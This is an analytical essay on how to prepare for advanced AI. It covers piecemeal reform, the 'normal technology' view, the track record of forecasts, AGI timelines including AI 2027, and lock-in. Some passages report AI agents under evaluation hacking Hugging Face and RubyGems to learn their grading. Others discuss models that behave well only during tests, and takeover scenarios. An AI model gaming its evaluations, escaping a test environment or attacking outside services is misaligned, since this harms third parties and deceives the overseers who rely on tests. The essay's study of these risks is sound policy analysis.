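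It can be hard to tell whether a reform is piecemeal. Popper himself, when he was writing his main political works, counted at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. Small steps can also add up to a change that nobody would have approved as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence to machines in this way.

Popper wanted governments to reduce misery and leave happiness to private effort. A critical review in Partisan Review (1959) quotes him on fighting "definite wrongs", such as poverty and unemployment. One advantage is that people who could never agree on an ideal society can often agree that nobody should die of cholera. People who disagree about whether machines should ever govern can agree that AI should not help anyone make a biological weapon. But although almost everyone thinks human extinction would be terrible, people disagree about whether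 AI makes it likely enough to count as a problem at hand. They also disagree about whether an end to paid work would be bad, since some would welcome it if everyone still had an income.

Kevin Kelly's protopianism puts more weight on the direction of change than Popper's method does. A protopia is a society that gets slightly better each year without ever becoming perfect, because each solution creates new problems. If well-being could be measured, a net improvement of 1% a year would double it in about 70 years. This works only if no year brings a loss too large to recover from.

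### Preparing without accurate predictions

Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, writing about nanotechnology, called predictability "irrelevant" to preparing for the future. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, they say preparation requires a foundation of knowledge, the ability to learn from experience, close attention to the present, and resilient institutions that can respond in time. A fire brigade prepares in roughly this way, by keeping a trained crew and a telephone line without knowing which house will burn.

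Bostrom replies that everything on the list depends on prediction. Experience is useful only if its lessons will still apply, and watching the present helps only if it indicates something about what will happen next. Choosing a resilient institution requires some idea of what it will face. Even the fire brigade assumes that water will put out most fires and that fires will spread slowly enough for a crew to arrive in time.

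This is a good answer to the word "irrelevant", but it does not refute much of Crow and Sarewitz's position. They said that preparation does not require *accurate* prediction, and the brigade needs only rough predictions. Bostrom agrees that flexible plans are often wise and that it sometimes makes sense just to react quickly. His more serious objection is that there may be traps people can avoid only if they see them in advance. A town could not rely on learning from fires, for example, if the first one could destroy the whole town.

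### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, apply this way of thinking to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI will transform society as electricity and the internet did, through slow changes in how people and organisations work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean predictable. Most observers did not foresee the popularity of AI companions or the psychological harm that flattering chatbots can do, while the election manipulation that many predicted had not happened. Narayanan and Kapoor don't try to predict beyond the next stage. They say that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but that trying to predict computers would have been futile.

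People who hold this view mainly argue that a long chain of causes connects better AI to its effects on society. They say the benefits and harms arise when people use AI, after developers have built it, so people have many chances to intervene.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject using probabilities to set policy on AI catastrophe. A car insurer can estimate the chance of a crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Nobody has a comparable record or model for AI catastrophe, and people's estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But a government that leaves AI alone also relies on a controversial belief, that the danger is small, and people who reject that belief still have to live with the risk.

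They recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that people can limit the damage when it does. They describe three groups of "no regret" policies that should help however AI develops. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press. The second builds knowledge, for instance by hiring more technical experts into government. The third includes early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers. "No regret" is slightly too strong, since officials could have spent the money and time on something else, but people with very different forecasts could support most of these policies.

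A fourth group of policies would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. It includes encouraging competition and releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to pursue these policies cautiously while improving their ability to change course. The two parts of this advice conflict, because no government can recall a model once thousands of people have copies.

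They accept this risk because they expect that attempts to confine powerful AI to a few organisations will fail. The technical knowledge is already widespread, and training costs keep falling. A society that relied on keeping AI scarce would be badly exposed when someone leaked a model or found a cheaper way to build one.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI's slow economic effects but not of its dangers. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he thinks AI is abnormal because it can develop dangerous abilities that surprise even its makers, and that this could justify stopping companies from selling it. Kapoor and Narayanan respond with the history of computer security in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). For years, automated tools have been far better than unaided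 people at finding software flaws, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them to find and repair the flaws in their own systems.

They admit that earlier changes in computer security were painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also admit that the US government is bad at the patient work across many agencies that resilience requires. So their proposal also depends on a forecast that governments will get better at ordinary administration before they need to.

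### What changed in 2026

In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents undergoing an evaluation got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The correction affects their central claim, because the agents attacked another company before anyone had put them to ordinary use.

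Still, they think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, so people had time to react. This is some evidence, but it is weaker than it appears, since agents that covered their tracks well would be missing from the record. The evidence would be more reassuring if investigators had also searched thoroughly for well-hidden incidents and found none.

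Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announce a research organisation that will measure progress towards it. In its founders' first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by AI agents. But by the time of the announcement, a Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm without human input, so those rejections are a poor guide to what AI can do in research more generally. The plan to keep measuring is sensible, and it concedes to Bostrom that people who mean to adapt need to know whether they will have time.

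### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen says that nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible. It also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and perhaps contributed to the wars of religion, but Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which means treating every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also suspects that long arguments about the future make people too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything could end than how a new society could hold together.

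Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen was inferring safety from ignorance. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, he argued, nobody would conclude that there was nothing to worry about just because they didn't know what was going to happen.

We can't give extinction a 1% chance just because it is one possibility on a list of a hundred, since the length of the list depends on how finely we divide up the other outcomes. If aliens were coming to Earth, they might be scientists, missionaries or traders, and we could go on adding harmless visitors until the danger seemed negligible.

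Past cases don't settle the matter either. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of farming has killed everyone, which suggests that AI is safe. But Alexander counts about a dozen times that a more intelligent species arose from an earlier human ancestor, and he says the newcomers wiped out their predecessors each time, which suggests the opposite. Although his history of these species is open to dispute, he argues that anyone who relies on the list of inventions has to explain why AI belongs on it.

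Alexander's own rule for complete ignorance has a similar problem. He says we should assign a probability of 50% to a statement we know nothing about. But if an unfamiliar object must be exactly one of three unfamiliar colours, we can't give each colour 50%, because the total would be 150%. His estimate of a 33% chance that AI causes extinction therefore has to rest on particular arguments about AI, as he accepts.

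Alexander's criticism is only partly fair to Cowen, who expects great upheaval and has funded work on making AI do what people intend. Cowen argues for going ahead because the long stability most Americans have known is ending anyway, so a country that turned AI down would face the upheaval without the benefits. Alexander does not answer this argument. But even if nobody can keep the world as it is, governments may still be able to choose a slower pace or more testing.

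Cowen is also less agnostic than he recommends being. He expects the good effects of AI to considerably outweigh the bad, and he rules out international cooperation. If nobody can foresee even the medium-term effects of such a technology, it is hard to see how he knows that the balance will be favourable. We cannot infer this from the printing press, because we judge it with five centuries of hindsight.

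Foreseeing that a particular machine will fail is also different from foreseeing what a technology will do to civilisation. *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an engineer who can tell that a reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society. The comparison helps only people who can describe in similar detail how an AI system would fail. Reactor engineers can use well-tested physics, but nobody yet has an equally reliable theory of how advanced AI behaves.

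### When many problems arrive at once

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill objects to protopianism because many huge problems arriving at once will need to be ranked. Popper would rank the worst misery first. This ranking clearly favours treating today's diseases over building more concert halls. It is less helpful when faster AI development might cure those diseases but increase the risk of a catastrophe, because someone then has to compare existing suffering with suffering that may never occur.

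Piecemeal engineers also find it harder to learn from reforms when many problems arrive together, because they need to keep other things roughly constant. If a government introduces ten reforms in the same year, there are 45 pairs that might affect each other, and it may be unable to tell which reform caused a rise in unemployment. It could introduce them one at a time, but if each needed two years of observation, the last result would arrive after 20 years, and AI would have changed a great deal by then.

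A defender of piecemeal reform can reply that these interactions are no easier to deal with under a blueprint, since the planners would have to foresee all of them. That seems right, and it is an argument for starting with reforms whose effects show up quickly, although these will not always be the most important ones.

### An example: testing frontier models

Suppose a government requires independent evaluators to test each of the most capable AI models for 30 days before release. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, regard testing before release as a fairly mild measure that can give defenders time to prepare. The first version of the rule will probably contain mistakes, but adaptation can fix many of them. If 30 days is too long, companies will complain and the government can shorten the period. If the evaluators forget to check the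 legal advice a model gives, users may notice when it is wrong, as happened when New York City's official chatbot told businesses to break the law. The operator can then correct the chatbot or switch it off.

The rule has a larger gap, because it applies only before release and the agents that hacked Hugging Face escaped during testing. A piecemeal reformer would extend the rule to a company's internal tests. She could do so without having predicted the incident, as long as she heard about it. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Europe's duty to report such incidents has important limits, and some may go unreported. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, but the details came out only around September.

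A delay like this can greatly increase the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flawed model causes one unit of harm in its first month and that the monthly harm doubles as more people use it. The total is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 units if the company withdraws the model after three months, and 4,095 units if it withdraws it after 12.

Some mistakes would remain even if everyone reported them immediately, because nobody could undo them.

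| | People can undo the mistake | People cannot undo it |
|---|---|---|
| People notice it soon | The test holds up harmless models | A company publishes the weights of a model that criminals use the next week |
| People do not notice it | The test misses a bias in a model that screens job applicants | A model behaves well only during tests, and copies spread before anyone finds out |

Adaptation works best in the top left of the table and worst in the bottom right. A model that can recognise a test and behave well during it will get good results, so the evaluators will have no reason to improve the test. If they discover the problem a year later, they can write a better rule for the next model, but the rule won't affect copies people have already downloaded.

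In the spirit of piecemeal engineering, the government can make some mistakes easier to find and correct, which moves them into easier parts of the table. It could require companies to run a new model on their own computers for six months before publishing the weights, so that they can still withdraw it if something goes wrong. It could also pay outside researchers to look for hidden failures.

They would not be enough if a model could do permanent damage the first time it escaped from a laboratory. The government would then have to decide how tightly to restrict development before any model had escaped, and for that it would need some estimate of the danger, however poor.

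## How well long-range forecasts have done

A government that has to restrict AI before anything has gone wrong must rely on a forecast, so it would help to know how accurate such forecasts usually are. The obvious way to find out is to collect old predictions about the decades ahead and count how many were right. Luke Muehlhauser tried this in 2019 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and reported in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that he had learned very little of value.

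Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Some precise forecasts are hard to check because nobody kept the right statistics. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and most had little reason to be careful, since nobody planned to check their answers. Without a simple rule to compare forecasters against, it is also hard to tell a skilled one from one who picked easy questions.

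The record also depends on what people were trying to forecast. It contains a fair amount of evidence about when new capabilities arrive, less about what they do to society, and almost none about the end game itself.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. She can meet this standard without being useful. In a town where it rains one day in five, someone who forecasts a 20% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but this doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

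The Brier score also rewards telling wet days from dry ones. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 90% chance of rain:

- If it rains, she scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
- If it stays dry, she scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is her average. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, which is easy to beat when events are rare. If only one event in ten happens, someone who always says 0% scores 0.10 without knowing anything about the subject.

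### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The most careful long-range study uses forecasts of up to 25 years that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored them after the 25 years had passed, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The 13 forecasters in 1988 and the 34 in 1997 estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Fifteen of the forecasters had worked professionally on nuclear weapons, and nine on borders or secession.

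Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other gives every country the true base rate, meaning how often the event went on to happen, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Brier scores | Years ahead | "No change" | True base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
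| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear experts did well. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to countries that went on to declare a bomb and 9% to those that did not, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. The experts' forecasts above 50% were also wrong less often, 23% of the time compared with 45% for non-experts. Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders, although both groups still beat the simple rules. Errors about borders also grew two and a half times as fast with each extra year as errors about nuclear weapons.

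This is real evidence against the claim that nobody can forecast politics decades ahead, but it rests on very few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. Pakistan's 1998 tests count five times because they fall within several of the periods that forecasters judged in both years, so the sample of events is much smaller than the number of scores. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. And because the bomb already existed, the experts could judge who would acquire it without foreseeing any new inventions.

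The 1997 group also estimated the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. The nuclear experts put it at 11% on average and the non-experts at 18%. Nobody used one, so the experts got the better score. But one nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the experts an average score of 0.85 and the non-experts 0.73 (lower scores are better).

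This problem is worst for forecasts of human extinction, because they can be scored only while people survive. Someone who gives extinction a probability of zero will therefore have a perfect Brier score whenever one can be calculated.

### Technology forecasts from the last century

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the year 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel rate each one. Eight experts independently scored the forecasts from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and a forecast passed if its average was 2 or lower (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). About 45 passed. The best-rated included cheap worldwide communications and the widespread use of computers in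 business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Getting 45 out of 100 right may be respectable for detailed forecasts made 33 years ahead, but Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the list. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, though he admits they were unclear about how far they meant to predict anything. If they gave each item a 90% chance, their Brier score was 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or about 0.45. Lower scores are better, and giving every item a 50% chance would have scored 0.25.

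The scale had a middle mark, "Not Yet", for things that might still happen. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture could say that many of the failed forecasts were wrong only about the date, and that hibernation, for example, may still be developed. This is a fair defence of the conjecture, which gives no dates, but it is little help to a planner who needs to know whether something will happen in her lifetime.

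Arb Research, a small consultancy, looked for forecasts in about a third of the non-fiction by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their fiction, and had contractors score them. Holden Karnofsky commissioned the work while he was co-head of Open Philanthropy, and his article *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for forecasts at least 30 years ahead. Some of these forecasts were only about what technology would be able to do. The rest were about how it would interact with the economy or culture, and their scores come from subtracting the first group's results from the totals.

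| Correct forecasts | All | Technology only | Economy and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would be using telephone screens to study documents. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thinks the record of Asimov and two other novelists is good enough to justify taking today's forecasts about AI seriously, because today's forecasters put in far more work than the novelists, who were guessing in their spare time. He disagrees with some of the scoring, and some of the correct predictions were easy, such as Heinlein's that there would be no time travel.

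All three writers did better on technology than on its effects. Together, they were right about technology 51% of the time and about the economy and culture 35% of the time. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of an older set of American predictions came true, and that predictions about the effects of technology again did significantly worse than those about technology itself. Experts in the relevant field did no better than anyone else.

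A forecast of a technology's effects can fail even if the technology arrives, because people may not use it as the forecaster expected. The economist John Kay (1998) looked back at Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in *The future is not what it used to be* and pointed out that automated grocery stores had become technically feasible but people didn't want them.

A forecaster's record can also get worse as the horizon lengthens. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made one set of predictions for 2009 and another for 2019. According to Karnofsky, about as many of the 2009 predictions were true as false, but false predictions for 2019 outnumbered true ones by nearly three to one.

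### Forecasting AGI

People have been making careful forecasts about AGI for only a few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the policy research organisation RAND Corporation, reviews the methods. Researchers survey experts and collect probabilities from prediction markets. They also model how much computing power AGI might need and when companies will have it, extend the trends in what AI can do, and write scenarios.

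Nearly all estimates from these methods have moved closer to the present. Sarma and colleagues consider this a stronger signal because the methods are independent. But the people who answer surveys, trade on markets and build models all watch the same new AI systems and read one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

The review also finds large gaps. No forecast of AGI has come due, so nobody can check whether the forecasters are calibrated. Leading benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, often stop being useful within two years because the best systems get nearly everything right. Few outsiders check the models that most influence governments and investors. Different wordings of a question about the same milestone can also move the estimate by 10 to 15 years.

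Short-range forecasts about AI can be checked, and their record is mixed. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the industry, makes predictions for the next 12 months and later grades them itself. Of its 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024, 31 were right, 8 partly right and 20 wrong. This is better than it sounds, because most were about unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover.

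Most forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd had also underestimated progress.

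### *AI 2027* and its record

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, has the best-known record of forecasting AI by writing detailed stories. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, which *AI 2027 vs. Reality* credits with foreseeing the boom in chatbots and "chain-of-thought" reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. These predictions are impressive for 2021, a year before ChatGPT. But a list of successes is weaker evidence than a score for every claim. Luu observes in *Futurist predictions* that poor forecasters often use a few accurate predictions to sell their next ones.

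The later scenario is easier to test properly because it contains many numbers and dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one ending, people slow down and manage the change carefully. In the other, a race with China continues and a superintelligence with bad goals kills everyone. Kokotajlo and colleagues were aiming for accuracy, but they thought that 2027 was only the most likely single year for AGI and that it would more probably come later. Eli Lifland, one of the group, said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people something to examine.

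Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, were the first to grade it in full. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that by early 2026 the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They had expected the best score on one software engineering benchmark to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. The leading American companies were at most two months apart, compared with three to nine months in the scenario.

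They used this pace to adjust the scenario's dates. The start and end of 2027 were 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, so if the pace stays the same, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. In August 2026, the group raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

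Progress then appeared to speed up abruptly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In August, they had thought it was well behind. Even in their most aggressive model, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had been less than 4%.

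One such surprise doesn't prove that the model was bad, but the whole scenario depends on how much AI speeds up research, and the forecasters had specialised in that question. The measurement is also uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate.

FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company whose staff had predicted slower progress and thought the scenario far-fetched, now finds many of its details uncomfortably close to reality. MIT Technology Review judged in December 2026 that the scenario had been largely right about revenue, electricity use, data-centre spending, coding and hacking. According to a summary of the article in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the scenario's social, economic and regulatory forecasts were badly wrong.

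The group's own marking in August gave a similar result. The forecast's biggest error was in predicting how much attention the public would pay to AI, at least as measured by the survey the group had chosen. The story also has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. So the difference Wise found in predictions from before the Second World War appears again in a forecast less than two years old.

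### Current estimates

The newest estimates for AGI are far apart, partly because the forecasters mean different things by it.

| Who made the estimate | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, surveyed in 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median of 2047 |
| The same researchers | Full automation of labour | Median of 2116 |
| Prediction markets and models of computing power, early 2026 | AGI, with varying definitions | 2030s |
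| Some forecasters, including heads of AI companies, early 2026 | AGI | Within one to four years |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The first four rows come from the review by Sarma and colleagues. The researchers' survey is now old. Its median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, and its median date for full automation was 48 years earlier. Full automation requires firms to use the machines as well as build them, but the 69 years between the two medians is a very long time for firms not to use machines that are better at everything. It seems more likely that many of the researchers had no settled view and answered each question separately.

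Lifland and colleagues have the most recent information and are the most willing to change their minds. In February 2026, Lifland's median for the full automation of coding was in the early 2030s and Kokotajlo's was 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Kokotajlo's had moved to mid-2028 by April. In November the whole group expected that in 2027 AI would replace even the best human AI researchers, which is harder than automating coding. Forecasters should respond to evidence, but estimates that move by several years within nine months may well move again.

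These estimates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments agree to a pause, as the group hopes, nobody will find out whether the forecasts were right. Readers can reasonably take the group's range seriously, especially since most other forecasters have recently underestimated the speed of AI progress, but 2027 remains uncertain.

### From capability to the end game

There is no track record for forecasts of the lasting state that AI will lead to. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for the widely read 2024 essay of that name, grades several of the essay's claims about AI progress but can only list as "pending" the claim that superintelligence will bring a decisive advantage in the 2030s. Both endings of *AI 2027* are also pending. The essay *The Promises and Pitfalls of Long-Term Forecasting* argues that the long-range answers in a forecasting tournament "read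 more like opinion polls" than forecasts.

Being right about benchmarks and revenue doesn't show that someone is right about the end game. The two endings of *AI 2027*, extinction and a careful slowdown, follow from nearly the same events, so getting those events right supports both equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gave the story a 20% chance and thought the endings equally likely, so each had a 10% chance. If accurate predictions lead her to raise the story's chance to 60%, each ending now has a 30% chance. She has good reason to worry more about extinction, but no new reason to think it more likely than the slowdown.

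The evidence that a good forecasting record shows sound judgement in general is poor. Tetlock's nuclear experts had an advantage on their own subject, but expertise gave no advantage on borders. Superforecasters who excel at geopolitics were among the worst at predicting AI progress. *AI 2027* was much more accurate about computing and revenue than about politics and public opinion.

Forecasting skill also depends on feedback. People who forecast capabilities can compare their numbers with new results every few months, and Lifland and colleagues have revised theirs repeatedly in a single year. A forecast of who will hold power a century after superintelligence can't be checked this way, but forecasters can get some feedback by breaking it into claims that can be tested sooner. Someone who expects people to lose their influence gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues do, could predict how much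 of a country's tax revenue will come from wages in 2035 and whether its government will have become less responsive to voters by then. Two failures would count against the larger forecast, but if both predictions came true, the forecaster would still have to judge whether later governments could reverse the change.

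## Whether the outcome will soon be fixed and can still be steered

Foreseeing a change also matters more when later governments cannot reverse it. Say a country has to choose between two ways of governing its AI systems. It has a 60% chance of picking the better one and loses a point for every year it lives with the worse one. If voters notice and correct a mistake after 20 years, the expected loss is 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, and research that raises the chance of choosing well to 70% saves 2 points. If nobody can correct the mistake for 10,000 years, the same research saves 1,000 points. So people who expect the outcome to stay open for centuries can mostly rely on piecemeal reform, while people who expect it to be fixed within a decade or two should spend heavily on research that improves foresight even slightly.

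### How rulers could make an arrangement permanent

Lock-in occurs when institutions, values or a balance of power become fixed for so long that later people cannot change them. MacAskill thinks the best discussion of it is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman on Forethought's website. He summarises and extends the report in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), one of his *Better Futures* essays.

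Finnveden and his co-authors define lock-in by how much uncertainty remains. Before lock-in, some feature of the long-run future could turn out in many ways. Afterwards, only a few of them have any real chance. Society can still change after lock-in. If the United States rather than China came to dominate the world after superintelligence, its government might change many times, but the range of likely futures would still have narrowed. An outcome can also be locked in when rulers are able to change course but never want to.

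The mechanism starts with a group, such as a country, company or alliance, that already has most of the world's military power and wants a constitution to last for ever. The group trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. Human founders can pass on their intentions only through books and pupils, but an AGI's values are stored in its neural weights, a file of numbers that a computer can copy exactly.

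The group stores the file in several places. If each of five sites had an independent 1% chance of losing its copy in any year, and the others always replaced it, the chance of losing all five in one year would be one in ten billion. A war could hit all five together, so the real risk would be higher. The group then builds soldiers and police that obey the constitution, refer doubtful cases to the AGI, and stop anyone from building disloyal machines. The AGIs that do the daily work may drift as they learn, so the group occasionally loads the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means.

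The last condition is that no outsider is strong enough to interfere. This would hold if one power dominated, or if defence were so much easier than attack that no power could conquer another. Two countries could also meet the condition by signing a treaty for both sides' AGIs to enforce, provided each country could inspect the other's AGIs well enough to know what they would do.

Storage is the least doubtful step in the plan. Exact copying preserves the numbers, but somebody still has to apply the constitution to situations its founders never imagined. An original that knows nothing of the past 500 years may not understand the case it has to judge, and teaching it about those years could change its judgement. The plan also depends on giving an AGI exactly the goals its makers intend, which developers cannot yet do reliably. If they learn how, they will remove one of the main dangers of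 superintelligence, but they will also give a tyrant the ability this plan now lacks.

### Why earlier attempts at permanence failed

China's first emperor planned a dynasty of ten thousand generations, and it fell within four years of his death. Hitler's thousand-year Reich lasted twelve years. Anyone who predicts that the next attempt at lasting rule will succeed has to explain why it would be different.

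MacAskill replies that past upheaval does not show that upheaval will continue, since a roulette ball moves wildly until it settles in one slot. The comparison shows only that upheaval could end. He argues more convincingly that advanced AI could remove the causes that brought down earlier regimes.

| What has ended past regimes | How AI might prevent it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
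| Founders die and their heirs want something else | Rulers live indefinitely, copy their minds or design their successors | Rulers change their minds over a very long life |
| Subjects rebel or soldiers refuse orders | Machines do the policing and fighting | Someone hacks the machines |
| Outsiders invade | One power dominates, or defence becomes much easier than attack | A new weapon favours attack |
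| New technology upsets the balance of power | Society discovers nearly everything there is to discover | Technological maturity is still far away |
| Rulers make mistakes or meet a natural disaster | Superintelligent advisers predict and plan | Nobody has the concepts to predict the next problem |

The first two columns follow MacAskill's essay. The remaining difficulties seem most serious in a regime's early decades, before technology stops changing and while the rulers would have the least practice.

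A permanent regime might look quite different from twentieth-century dictatorships. MacAskill points out that rulers who design their subjects' preferences do not need to spy on them, because the subjects will sincerely support the regime. He also worries about this ability in a democracy. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when an older generation dies and a new one replaces it. If morality advances in the same way, well-meaning parents could end its progress by making their children's values permanent. Adults might make their own values permanent too, for instance if a zealot chose to make his faith immune to evidence.

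Rulers would not need all these technologies at the start. A world government that could hold power for ten years might use that time to secure another 20, and use those to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". To last for ever, the government would also have to become less likely to fall in each successive period. If it had a 90% chance of surviving each one, it would more likely than not have fallen by the end of the seventh, after 1,270 years. If the chance of failure were 10% in the first period and halved in each later one, the government would have an 81% chance of never falling.

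MacAskill's forecast is more moderate than these mechanisms might suggest. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread, to fall by about a third this century. If there were only two possible futures, one good and one bad, and each had a 50% chance today, the variance would fall by a third if the chances became 79% for one and 21% for the other by 2100. That would be a very large change for one century, but it would still leave much for later generations to decide. He expects most of the fall to come from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

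### Competition with nobody in charge

A ruling group can lock in an outcome only if it has the power to decide that outcome. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that competition will matter more than anyone's decisions, because the future will consist mostly of whatever grows and spreads best. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he criticised Karnofsky's claim that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky himself lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

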